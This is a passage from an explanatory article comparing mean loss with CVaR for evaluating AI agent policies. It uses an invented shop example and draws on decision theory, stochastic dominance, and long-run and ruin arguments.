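Lambros and Melo simulated this problem with a policy that affected eight markets differently. They estimated the average change in welfare for the worst-off quarter of the population, then moved people from the markets that did best to those that did worst. The average fell from −0.091 to −0.206. Larger samples from the original population did not help. They propose calculating the worst CVaR over all populations within a chosen statistical distance of the original. In this simulation, a distance of 0.028 was enough, although the actual shift was 0.080. An evaluator still has to guess the distance in advance, and the method allows only for changes in the mix of markets,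 not in what happens within each.

### Runs and conditions

When an evaluator tests a policy under several conditions, CVaR can average the worst runs or the worst conditions. For run-level CVaR, the evaluator pools the runs, gives each its proper weight and averages the worst fraction α. For condition-level CVaR, the evaluator first calculates the mean loss in each condition and then averages the worst α of those means.

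Suppose there are ten equally weighted conditions, each failure costs 1, and α is 10%. One policy fails 50% of the time in one condition and never in the other nine. Another fails 5% of the time in every condition.

| | Fails 50% of the time in one condition | Fails 5% of the time in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Run-level CVaR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Condition-level CVaR | 0.5 | 0.05 |

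Both policies fail in 5% of all runs. Failures therefore make up half of each policy's worst 10% of runs, and run-level CVaR is the same for both. Condition-level CVaR, which here covers only the worst condition, differs tenfold between them.

At the same α, condition-level CVaR is never higher than run-level CVaR, whatever the distribution of losses. Lambros and Melo prove the corresponding inequality for people and groups, and credit Nathan Kallus with an equivalent result from 2023. Reweighting a condition also reweights its runs, so any mean loss that reweighting conditions can produce, reweighting runs can produce too. The reverse isn't true, because reweighting a condition changes the weight of its good and bad runs by the same factor.

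Condition-level CVaR can hide rare disasters. For the shop's policy B at α = 5%, condition-level CVaR is 0.26, the mean loss with changed data formats, while run-level CVaR is 1.6. The condition-level figure is lower because it averages the losses from deleted records with those from hundreds of successful runs under the same condition. Splitting the conditions more finely narrows the gap, and the two measures would be equal if every run had its own condition.

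Condition-level CVaR suits an evaluator who is unsure how common each condition will be. It is the highest mean loss possible if no condition becomes more than 1/α times as common as forecast, so it naturally complements the weighted mean. Run-level CVaR suits an evaluator who worries about individual bad outcomes in any condition. Both measures require weights for the conditions. Lambros and Melo stress that the tail is a share of the population, not of the groups, so "the worst 10%" of conditions should mean the worst conditions that together account for 10% of use.

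### Choosing the tail level

The tail level determines how far CVaR departs from the mean. At 100% it equals the mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst loss that can occur. For the shop's policies:

| α | Runs averaged out of 1,000 | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 20 |

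Policy B looks better at α = 10% and worse at α = 5%, so an evaluator who chooses α after seeing the results can also choose which policy comes out ahead.

Many users choose the tail level by convention. Gotoh and colleagues mention 5% and 1% as typical values. Banks use 2.5%, since the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile. The committee chose that figure largely for continuity, judging in its 2013 review that the new measure would capture about as much risk as the old VaR at 1%, while being more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. For normally distributed losses, VaR at 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR at 2.5% lies 2.34 above. The losses of the shop's agent look nothing like a normal distribution, so this close match is no reason to use 2.5% for them.

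Under the worst-case reading, α reflects how much more common difficult cases could become in real use. An evaluator who thinks they could become up to five times as common would choose α = 1/5, or 20%. Choosing 1% means preparing for a hundredfold increase, which may be excessive for a shop whose customers change slowly, but not for an agent that attackers will steer towards its rarest mistakes.

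Sometimes a particular loss, such as one that triggers compensation or a legal review, matters more than a particular share of runs. In that case, Lambros and Melo fix the loss and find the share of worst runs whose average loss equals it. This share is called the "buffered probability of exceedance". If the shop's limit is an average loss of 4, or forty minutes of work, the share for B is 2%, because its worst 20 runs in 1,000 lose 80 in total. No tail of A has an average loss as high as 4. The buffered probability can be much larger than the share of people who lose at least the threshold amount, although Lambros and Melo describe it as that share. Only 0.4% of B's runs lose 4 or more, but each of them loses so much more than 4 that the worst 2% average 4.

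A small α also leaves few runs to average, which makes the estimate less certain. The Basel Committee concedes that, at the 99.9th percentile over a year, banks cannot reliably check their default models against actual losses by the usual methods.

### Blends of the mean and CVaR

An evaluator can also combine the two metrics:

blend = (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. All blends of this kind satisfy the six axioms. Gotoh and colleagues show that they too are worst-case means, with a floor as well as a ceiling on how far the probabilities can change. With w = 0.5 and α = 5%, no run can become less than half as common or more than 10.5 times as common. Pure CVaR allows good runs to vanish altogether, which is rarely a realistic shift, so the floor makes the worst case more plausible.

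The weight is hard to interpret because CVaR is usually much larger than the mean. With w = 0.5, the blend is 0.55 for policy A and 0.84 for policy B. The mean losses differ by only 0.02 while the CVaRs differ by 0.6, so CVaR largely determines the ranking even with an even split, and A has the lower blend at any weight on CVaR above 3.2%. Before settling on a weight, an evaluator can calculate the point at which the ranking changes and judge whether the choice between the policies should depend on it.

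## When the two metrics rank policies alike and when they disagree

The mean and CVaR often rank two policies the same way, and an evaluator can sometimes tell this before calculating CVaR. Whether they agree depends mainly on how much failures vary in severity and on whether the fraction of runs that are imperfect is below α.

### Pass/fail losses

Suppose every success has a loss of 0, every failure has a loss of 1, and a policy fails with probability p. If p is at least α, failures fill the whole tail and CVaR is 1. If p is smaller, failures fill only a share p/α of the tail and successes fill the rest. Therefore,

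CVaR = the smaller of 1 and p/α

The mean loss is the failure probability p. CVaR rises to 1 as p grows and then stays there, so it never ranks a policy that fails more often ahead of one that fails less often. If the loss from every failure is c instead of 1, both metrics are multiplied by c and the same holds.

CVaR can, however, miss differences that the mean picks up:

| Failure rate | Mean loss | CVaR at 5% |
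|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 6% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1 |

When all failures are equally severe, CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate and can hide large improvements. For example, cutting the failure rate from 60% to 6% would not change CVaR at 5%.

Bourigault and colleagues give the same formula for scores, where CVaR is the larger of 0 and 1 − p/α. In one of their tests, language models review answers to numerical questions about companies' financial reports. Scoring each answer as right or wrong would have ignored the size of the error, so Bourigault and colleagues gave partial credit. An answer gets half marks if its error, beyond a small tolerance, is as large as the correct value, and less if the error is larger.

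### Failures rarer than the tail level

Even when losses are graded, CVaR may contain no more information than the mean. Bourigault and colleagues prove this in a proposition titled "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". They state it for scores. In terms of losses, let ℓ be the lowest loss that a run can have, and call every run with a higher loss imperfect. If the share of imperfect runs is smaller than α, then

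CVaR = [mean − (1 − α) × ℓ] / α

The proof takes a few lines. Sort the runs from worst to best and split them into the worst share α and the remaining share 1 − α. The overall mean is α times the average of the first part plus 1 − α times the average of the second. The first average is CVaR by definition. All the imperfect runs fit into the first part, so every run in the second part has the loss ℓ. This gives

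mean = α × CVaR + (1 − α) × ℓ

and solving for CVaR gives the formula. The severity of the failures affects CVaR only through the mean, however unequal the failures are.

A successful request costs the shop nothing, so ℓ is 0, and CVaR is the mean divided by α as long as all of a policy's imperfect runs fit into the tail. They do for policy B at α = 5%, so its CVaR is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. Policy A's imperfect runs make up 10% of its total, so only half of them fit, and its CVaR is 1 rather than the 0.10/0.05 = 2 that the formula would give.

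Bourigault and colleagues require the share of imperfect runs to be strictly below α, although the formula also holds when the two are equal. They require strict inequality because they use the formula to decide which steps of a workflow to test most, and it must still hold when the probabilities change slightly. They also require a fixed grid of values to contain every score a run can build up, which their way of calculating CVaR needs but the formula doesn't.

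This comparison requires both policies to have the same best possible loss. Suppose the shop adds a safeguard to policy B in which an employee spends 30 seconds confirming each request. This adds 0.05 to the loss and halves the rate of deleted records.

| | Policy B | Policy B with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a successful run | 0 | 0.05 |
| Share of runs with a deleted record | 0.4% | 0.2% |
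| Mean loss | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CVaR at 5% | 1.6 | 0.85 |

The original version has the lower mean and the version with the safeguard has the lower CVaR, although both delete records in far fewer than 5% of runs. The formula still works for each version, but ℓ differs between them, so a lower mean no longer guarantees a lower CVaR.

Finely graded scores often violate the condition too. In the block-pushing task of Paiola and colleagues, a run that covers 98% of the goal counts as imperfect, so imperfect runs can easily make up more than 5% or 10% of the total. The condition is more likely to hold for agents that usually complete a task perfectly. Bourigault and colleagues found that, on 45–51% of the financial questions, each workflow step had exactly the same relative influence on the mean and on CVaR at 10%, as their proposition predicts when failures are rare. The influences differed on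 MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which the models failed more often.

The proposition matters most to an evaluator who uses CVaR to guard against catastrophes. These three invented policies have the same mean loss:

| Failures | Cost of each | Mean | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 8 | 20 |
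| 4 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 8 | 80 |

In the shop's units, a cost of 2,000 is about two months of an employee's working time. At α = 5%, CVaR multiplies the expected cost of this catastrophe by 20, but it does the same to the twenty-minute failures in the first row, so the catastrophe still counts only in proportion to its expected cost. CVaR at 1% distinguishes the first policy from the other two, but only a tail level below 0.4% distinguishes the second from the third.

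### How a reversal comes about

If the best possible loss is 0, CVaR cannot exceed the mean divided by α, because the total loss of the worst runs cannot exceed the total loss of all runs. CVaR reaches this limit only if every run with a loss above 0 falls in the tail.

CVaR can therefore reverse the mean's ranking only in favour of a policy whose fraction of imperfect runs is greater than α. Suppose policy A has a higher mean loss than policy B but a lower CVaR. B's CVaR is at most B's mean divided by α, which is less than A's mean divided by α. A's CVaR is lower still, so some of A's losses must fall outside the tail, which means that more than a fraction α of its runs are imperfect. If the policy with the higher mean has fewer imperfect runs than that, the evaluator already knows that CVaR will agree with the mean.

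In the shop example, A has the higher mean, and its imperfect runs make up 10% of the total. A reversal is thus possible at any α below 10%. The total losses of the worst runs show where it happens:

| α | Worst runs out of 1,000 | Their total loss, A | Their total loss, B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 80 | 1 | 8 | A |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 80 | 1 | 1.6 | A |
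| 8% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.4 | B |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | B |

B's four worst runs account for its entire loss of 80, so adding more runs to the tail doesn't increase its total. A's total grows by 1 with each added run until it reaches 100. The totals are equal at 80 runs, which is why the ranking flips at α = 8%.

At α = 5%, A ranks higher only because half of its wrong refunds fall outside the tail. Within the tail, a deleted record still counts as much as twenty wrong refunds.

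The flip level is B's mean loss divided by the cost of one of A's failures, or 0.08/1. It therefore depends on the estimate of what a deleted record costs:

| Cost of a deleted record | Lower mean | Lower CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | B | B |
| Between 12.5 and 25 | B | A |
| Above 25 | A | A |

At α = 5%, the mean and CVaR disagree only if restoring a record takes between about two hours and four hours ten minutes. A shop that is sure it takes an hour can choose B without deciding between the two. A smaller α widens the range. At 1%, they disagree for any cost between 2.5 and 25, while at 10% they never disagree.

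Policies with nearly equal means, like A and B, also occur in practice. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harm from language models, reports several models with similar mean risk but very different CVaR.

### Comparing policies at every tail level

An evaluator who doesn't want to settle on one α can plot CVaR at every level. If one policy's curve is never above the other's, that policy has second-order stochastic dominance over the other, so every risk-averse evaluator will consider it at least as good.

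The usual definition of this dominance uses the average amount by which losses exceed a cutoff t, E[max(L − t, 0)]. One policy dominates another if its average excess is no higher than the other's at every cutoff. *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2002) proves that this is equivalent to having a CVaR that is no higher at every level. The paper uses scores, where higher is better, instead of losses, so the dominating policy's tail average is at least as high at every level.

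Half of the proof follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which adds the average excess, divided by α, to the cutoff and takes the smallest result over all cutoffs. If one policy's average excess is no higher than another's at every cutoff, none of its results is higher, so its smallest result isn't either. For the other half, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński use convex duality, a way of describing a curve by its tangent lines. They show that the curve of tail totals and the curve of average excesses determine each other, so an ordering of one carries over to the other. At α = 100% the tail average is the mean, so a dominating policy never has the worse mean.

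The cutoffs explain why all risk-averse evaluators agree. In expected utility theory, such an evaluator assigns each loss a degree of harm and compares the policies' average harm. Harm increases with the loss, and each additional unit of loss adds at least as much harm as the one before. Any harm curve of this shape is a sum of excesses over various cutoffs, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight, plus a constant. So if one policy's average excess is no higher than another's at every cutoff, its average harm is no higher either, whichever curve the evaluator uses. This includes evaluators who use the mean, which is the limiting case where every unit of loss does equal harm.

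The agreement extends beyond expected utility. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, study how a planner should allocate a benefit such as a college place or job training. They consider risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, never rate a better outcome lower, rise by the amount of any fixed gain added to every outcome, and favour diversification. Under some technical conditions, one policy dominates another exactly when all these measures rate it at least as high, because each measure can be built from CVaRs at different tail levels. Burgh and Melo conclude that the choice of measure is irrelevant when one policy dominates. In their analysis, risk aversion substantially changed who should receive a place in the college attendance data, but provably made no difference in the data from a job-training programme.

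Dominance can also show that a metric is unsuitable. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) states the requirement that if all risk-averse investors agree that one loss is riskier than another, the riskier loss must not get the better rating. The mean and CVaR at any level meet this requirement, but the pass rate does not. If a deleted record cost 30, A would have the lower CVaR at every level and would dominate B, yet B would still have the higher pass rate. VaR also fails because a dominating policy can look worse at a single percentile, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out.

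Agreement between the mean and CVaR at one level is much weaker evidence than dominance. The three policies with a mean loss of 0.08 also tie on CVaR at 5%. But the one with frequent, small failures dominates the one with failures of 20, which dominates the one with failures of 2,000. An evaluator who looked only at the mean and CVaR at 5% would miss this ranking, which all risk-averse evaluators agree on.

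### Checking test runs for dominance

With the same number of equally weighted runs for each policy, the check requires only sorting and adding. Cerqueti, Cesarone and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application*, use it to compare the errors of seven formulas that describe how investment portfolios divide up their money. They sort each formula's errors and compare the average of the j worst, for every j from 1 to the number of errors. Comparing the totals gives the same answer, as in this invented example with five runs per policy:

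| Number of worst runs | First policy: loss of the last run added | First policy: total | Second policy: loss of the last run added | Second policy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The first policy's total is never higher, so it dominates in these runs, even though its second-worst run is worse than the second policy's. A stricter test, first-order stochastic dominance, compares the runs rank by rank, and neither policy passes it here. If a policy passes, everyone who wants lower losses prefers it, including people who enjoy taking risks. When all failures have the same loss, the policy that fails less often always passes, so no choice of α can reverse a ranking based on pass/fail losses.

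If the shifted conditions have different weights, or one policy has more runs than the other, the evaluator compares equal shares of the total weight instead of equal numbers of runs. The evaluator only needs to check the shares at which either policy's sorted losses change value, which for the shop are 0.4%, 10% and 100%. The worst 0.4% of runs lose less under A, while the worst 10% lose less under B, so neither policy dominates.

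One policy can still dominate another in a sample by luck. The first comparison, with j = 1, uses only one run of each policy, so a single catastrophe in the next test could overturn it.

### When the curves cross

If the CVaR curves cross, risk-averse evaluators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. A shop that cares about every minute its employees lose would choose B, which has a mean loss of 0.08 compared with 0.10 for A. In another shop, employees can handle up to ten minutes of extra work per request, and only time beyond that causes harm. That shop would choose A, because its average harm is 0 under A and 0.004 × 19 = 0.076 under B.

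Burgh and Melo describe the choice of risk measure in such cases as a trade-off between average welfare and the welfare of the worst off. They compare it to the inequality-aversion parameter that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970, which sets how much an analyst minds unequal incomes. More test runs can locate the crossing point more precisely, but they can't determine how to make this trade-off.

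An evaluator can at least report the range of α for which a shop would choose each policy. Between A and B, A has the lower CVaR when α is below 8%, and B does when α is above 8%. The shop then only has to decide whether the tail level it cares about is above or below 8%, which is easier than defending an exact level.

When the curves cross only slightly, Cerqueti and colleagues use a form of approximate dominance. They calculate the difference in CVaR for every possible number of worst runs, add up the differences that count against each candidate, and choose the candidate with the smaller sum. For 1,000 runs of each of the shop's policies, with exactly 100 wrong refunds and four deleted records, the sum is about 48 against A and 231 against B.

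A therefore wins, although B has the lower CVaR at 920 of the 1,000 tail sizes. B's advantage at those sizes is small, while A's advantage at the smallest tail sizes is as large as 19. This method weights every tail size equally, which is a choice about how much the extremes should matter. A would still win if we considered only tails of 5% or less, but we would choose B if we considered only tails of 10% or more.

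An evaluator can also use a blend of the mean and CVaR to rank policies whose curves cross. If a single policy has the lowest blend, no other candidate dominates it, because a dominating policy would have a mean and CVaR at least as low. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove a more general version for portfolios. If several policies tie for the lowest blend, one of them may dominate another, as with the three policies that share a mean of 0.08 and a 5% CVaR of 1.6. An evaluator can break such a tie by comparing the policies' CVaRs at smaller tail levels.

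## Whether a catastrophe should count for more than its expected cost

According to a well-known argument in decision theory, evaluators should use the mean even when CVaR curves cross, as long as each loss reflects how bad the failure is.

### The argument for expected cost

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for rational preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

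- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers a first gamble to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third.
- Continuity: if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

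Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of a number that measures how good each outcome is. Reversing the sign of this number makes it a loss, and expected utility becomes the mean loss.

For example, the shop considers a wrong refund worse than a smooth run and better than a deleted record. By continuity, the shop finds some probability of a deleted record exactly as bad as a wrong refund for sure. Suppose that probability is 1 in 20, which is what a loss of 20 for a deleted record means in this theory. Policy A causes a wrong refund in 10% of runs. By independence, the shop can replace each wrong refund with a 1-in-20 chance of a deleted record, so A is as bad as a policy that deletes a record in 0.5% of runs. Policy B deletes a record in 0.4% of runs, so B is better.

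The loss need not equal working time. A deleted record might take as long to rebuild as twenty wrong refunds take to correct, but it might also lose the shop a customer. If the shop therefore considers a deleted record as bad as thirty wrong refunds, B's mean loss rises to 0.12 and A becomes the better choice. On this view, the loss should already reflect any concern about catastrophes. An evaluator who raises the loss out of caution and then averages only the worst runs counts the same concern twice.

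### Shaping the costs or choosing the tail

Majumdar and Pavone accept that assigning higher costs to bad outcomes makes minimizing the mean favor more cautious policies, but they warn that this can quickly turn into "cost function hacking" and lead a robot to behave irrationally. They also ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car's average behavior is not to crash. This objection is weak, since a mean loss includes every crash in proportion to its probability and cost. If the mean looks reassuring although crashes are fairly common, somebody has set the cost of a crash too low.

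The warning about hacking has better support. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximize expected utility and whose utility curve explains their caution. If such a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich they were, they must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount of money. So a cost curve that produces sensible caution about small losses can produce absurd caution about large ones.

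But choosing α is also a judgment. Majumdar and Pavone don't say which of the metrics that satisfy their axioms a robot should use, but they suggest learning one from how people assess risk in the application. In the shop, A wins on the mean if the evaluator raises the loss from a deleted record above 25, and on CVaR if the evaluator sets α below 8%. The loss is somewhat easier to defend, because the shop can check it against repair times and lost customers. To justify α in a similar way, the evaluator would have to estimate how much more common the difficult cases could become.

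### How easy test cases reverse a CVaR ranking

CVaR violates the independence axiom, which affects testing in practice. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs of each of the shop's policies and adds 1,000 simple requests that neither policy ever gets wrong.

| | Mean of A | Mean of B | CVaR of A at 5% | CVaR of B at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 runs | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| With 1,000 easy runs added | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

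The worst 5% now consists of 100 runs. A's 100 wrong refunds fill it, so A's CVaR stays at 1. B still has four deleted records, but their total loss of 80 is now averaged over 100 runs instead of 50, so B's CVaR falls from 1.6 to 0.8. This reverses the CVaR ranking, although the policies behave as before. Both means fall by half, so their order stays the same.

Adding runs without losses has the same effect as raising α. If these additions double the number of runs, CVaR at 5% becomes what CVaR at 10% was before. The shop's policies tie at an α of 8% on the original runs, which is equivalent to adding 600 runs without losses. A supplier selling policy B could therefore make it compare more favorably by adding such runs to the test, for example questions about opening hours.

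The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the mix of test cases before seeing any results and by stating which requests the 5% refers to. If half of the shop's real requests are easy, the correct CVaR for B is 0.8 over all requests and 1.6 over the difficult ones. If a report gives only "CVaR at 5%", the reader can't tell which of these it is.

### Yaari's dual theory

Some serious theories of choice do without independence, which many people consider an obvious requirement. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) replaces independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. In the shop, making half of the requests harmless mixes probabilities and reverses the CVaR ranking. If an insurer instead pays half of every loss, only the payments change. The CVaRs at 5% become 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so A still ranks first, as Yaari's axiom requires.

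Expected utility leaves the probabilities alone and can bend the payments, for example by treating a loss of $2,000 as more than twice as bad as one of $1,000. As EconPort's *The Dual Theory* explains, Yaari's theory does the reverse. For losses that are never negative, its measure of risk is

risk = ∫ g(P(L > t)) dt, for t from 0 upwards

where g is a function that adjusts the probability of losing more than t. With g(p) = p, the result is the mean. With g(p) equal to p/α or 1, whichever is smaller, it is CVaR. At α = 5%, this g multiplies small probabilities by 20, as in the worst-case reading of CVaR.

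CVaR is therefore a special case of a theory with its own consistent axioms. But EconPort notes that the dual theory has its own anomalies, the reverse of those in expected utility. One limitation is that, because the theory does not transform payments, making every loss a thousand times larger would leave the ranking the same, even if the shop could easily absorb the original losses and the larger ones would bankrupt it.

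### Buchak's defence of caution

Yaari's axioms show that weighting the tail can be consistent, but they don't give a reason to do it. Buchak offers one with an example of two people who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by saying that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first, which is false of Bob.

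In her view, a person who knows how good and how likely each outcome is must still decide how to trade a secure result against the chance of a better one. Her theory permits several answers where expected utility theory permits only one, so it allows caution about the tail without requiring it.

She supports this with a famous example by Maurice Allais, which consists of two separate choices:

| Choice | First gamble | Second gamble |
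|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| 2 | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1 million for certain |

Most people take the first gamble in choice 1 and the certain million in choice 2. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts can produce both preferences, but a blend of the mean and CVaR can. In choice 2, the first gamble has a mean of $1.39 million, and its worst 5% of outcomes average $0.8 million. The blend ranks the certain million higher if CVaR has more than about 66% of the weight. In choice 1, the worst 5% of outcomes are zero for both gambles, so the blend ranks the first higher because its mean is higher.

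Defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing is worse in choice 2, because the person will regret having turned down a certain million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one worry is that this reply makes the theory trivial. If anyone may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference doesn't fit the theory, its axioms no longer rule anything out.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For policy A, the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and the shop avoids it with a probability of 90%, so the risk-weighted loss is 1 − r(0.9). For B, it is 20 × [1 − r(0.996)]. The result depends on the weighting function:

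| Weighting function | Weighted loss of A | Weighted loss of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p, the mean | 0.10 | 0.08 | B |
| r(p) = p² | 0.19 | 0.16 | B |
| r(p) = p⁶ | 0.47 | 0.48 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 1 | 1.6 | A |

The function p², Buchak's standard example of a cautious attitude, still ranks B above A. CVaR at 5% is far more extreme because it gives no weight to an improvement that has a probability of 95% or less, so A's 90% chance of a perfect run does not affect its score. Her argument supports giving extra weight to bad outcomes, but an evaluator needs a further reason for a sharp cutoff at 5%.

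Buchak's theory is also sensitive to what else the evaluator includes. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) place the Allais gambles in the context of everything else that might happen in a person's life. If this is done in one natural way, the version of the theory in Buchak's book becomes risk-seeking. The shop's easy requests cause a similar problem on a small scale.

### Many independent runs

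A shop applies its policy to many requests. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 0.04% chance of losing money, so his answer seems sensible.

Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called this kind of reasoning a fallacy of large numbers. He showed that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that without this assumption about wealth, an expected-utility maximizer can consistently refuse one bet and accept many. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, showed that Buchak's theory can explain the colleague's answer even if every dollar is worth the same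 to him. With r(p) = p², he values one bet at −$25 but accepts any series of three or more.

The shop's policies behave in the same way. If failures are independent, the total loss over n requests is roughly normally distributed when n is large, with a mean of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for one request. The worst 5% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so

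CVaR of the total ≈ nμ + 2.06 × σ√n

For A, μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.30. For B, they are 0.08 and 1.26.

| Requests | CVaR of A's total | CVaR of B's total | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 162 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,062 | 1,060 | nearly tied |
| 100,000 | 10,196 | 8,823 | B |

The two are equal when B's advantage in the mean offsets its larger spread:

0.02 × n = 2.06 × (1.26 − 0.30) × √n

This gives √n ≈ 99, or n just under 10,000. The normal approximation slightly understates B's risk, because a few deleted records can make the total very large but it can't fall below zero. Correcting for this raises the crossover to about 11,000 requests. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a month, A has the lower CVaR over one month and B over two years.

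Samuelson was right that repetition doesn't make the risk disappear. The standard deviation of B's total loss grows from 40 at 1,000 requests to 400 at 100,000. But B's advantage in mean total loss grows faster, from 20 to 2,000, so it goes from half the standard deviation to five times it.

Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that if two options have different expected values, the one with the higher expected value also has the higher risk-weighted value after enough independent repetitions. This holds for any continuous weighting function in Buchak's theory, including CVaR's at any fixed α.

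Thoma concludes that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative to expected utility, because a person who plans ahead should treat each small gamble as part of a lifetime of gambles. Wilkinson disagrees, arguing that the theories can still differ when two options have equal expected values, when the person is extremely cautious, or when the stakes are so high that no realistic number of other decisions can offset them. He also points out that Thoma's argument relies on the disputed principle that people should plan for the whole series and stick to the plan. This dispute hardly matters to the shop, which chooses a policy once and then uses it for thousands of requests.

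### Shared flaws

The calculation for many requests assumes that failures are independent, but every copy of a policy has the same flaws. Suppose B deletes records only after a certain database update, which the supplier has a 4% chance of installing. If the update is installed, B deletes a record in 10% of requests. The probability of a deletion in a single request is still 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, so the mean loss and the CVaR for one request are the same as before.

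With the update, the shop loses about 200,000 over 100,000 requests. This happens in 4% of cases, so the CVaR at 5% is 0.04 × 200,000/0.05 = 160,000, compared with 8,823 for independent failures. That is 1.6 per request, the same as for a single request, so repetition has not reduced the risk.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static from resampled uncertainty about how a system behaves. Under static uncertainty, the unknown probabilities are drawn once and stay fixed, while under resampled uncertainty they are drawn again at every step. A flaw in a policy is usually static, because the same policy handles every request. The long-run argument for the mean applies to the independent part of the risk, so an evaluator who expects flaws shared across requests should calculate CVaR for the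 total loss over the whole period of use.

### Losses that end the activity

Repetition also doesn't help a shop that has to close partway through. Suppose the shop must close if repairs take more than 25 hours in a month, which is a loss of 150. With 1,000 requests a month, A almost never exceeds this limit. B exceeds it whenever it deletes eight or more records, which happens in about 5% of months. With B, the shop has less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 months, so it will almost certainly close before it can benefit from B's lower CVaR over 100,000 requests.

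*Meetup Notes*, a forum discussion of Ole Peters's work, reports his more general claim that expected utility theory often overlooks this kind of problem in repeated bets. For example, suppose a bet raises an investor's capital by 50% or lowers it by 40%, with equal probability. The expected gain is 5% per round. But a win and a loss together leave 90% of the capital (1.5 × 0.6), so an investor who stakes everything each time typically loses about 5% per round.

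Both examples show that the option with the higher average doesn't always win in the long run. They don't refute expected cost, because the evaluator can include the consequences of closing in the loss. B saves the shop 20 a month on average but has a 5% chance of closing it. If the loss from closing exceeds about 400, or 67 hours of work, A also has the lower mean. For the investor, the bet becomes unattractive if utility is the logarithm of capital.

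### Infinite expected losses

Some distributions have such heavy tails that the expected loss is infinite. The standard example is a version of the St. Petersburg game in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads, losing $2 if heads comes up on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected loss, so the sum has no limit. The average loss per game tends to keep growing as more games are played, and is typically around $10 over a thousand games and $20 over a million.

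In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might give no usable answer for climate change, because the expected loss of welfare can be infinite if the probability of extreme warming falls too slowly as the warming gets worse. William Nordhaus and other critics replied that this result depends on special assumptions, in particular that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a cap on the harm, the expected loss is finite, although it may depend heavily on the cap.

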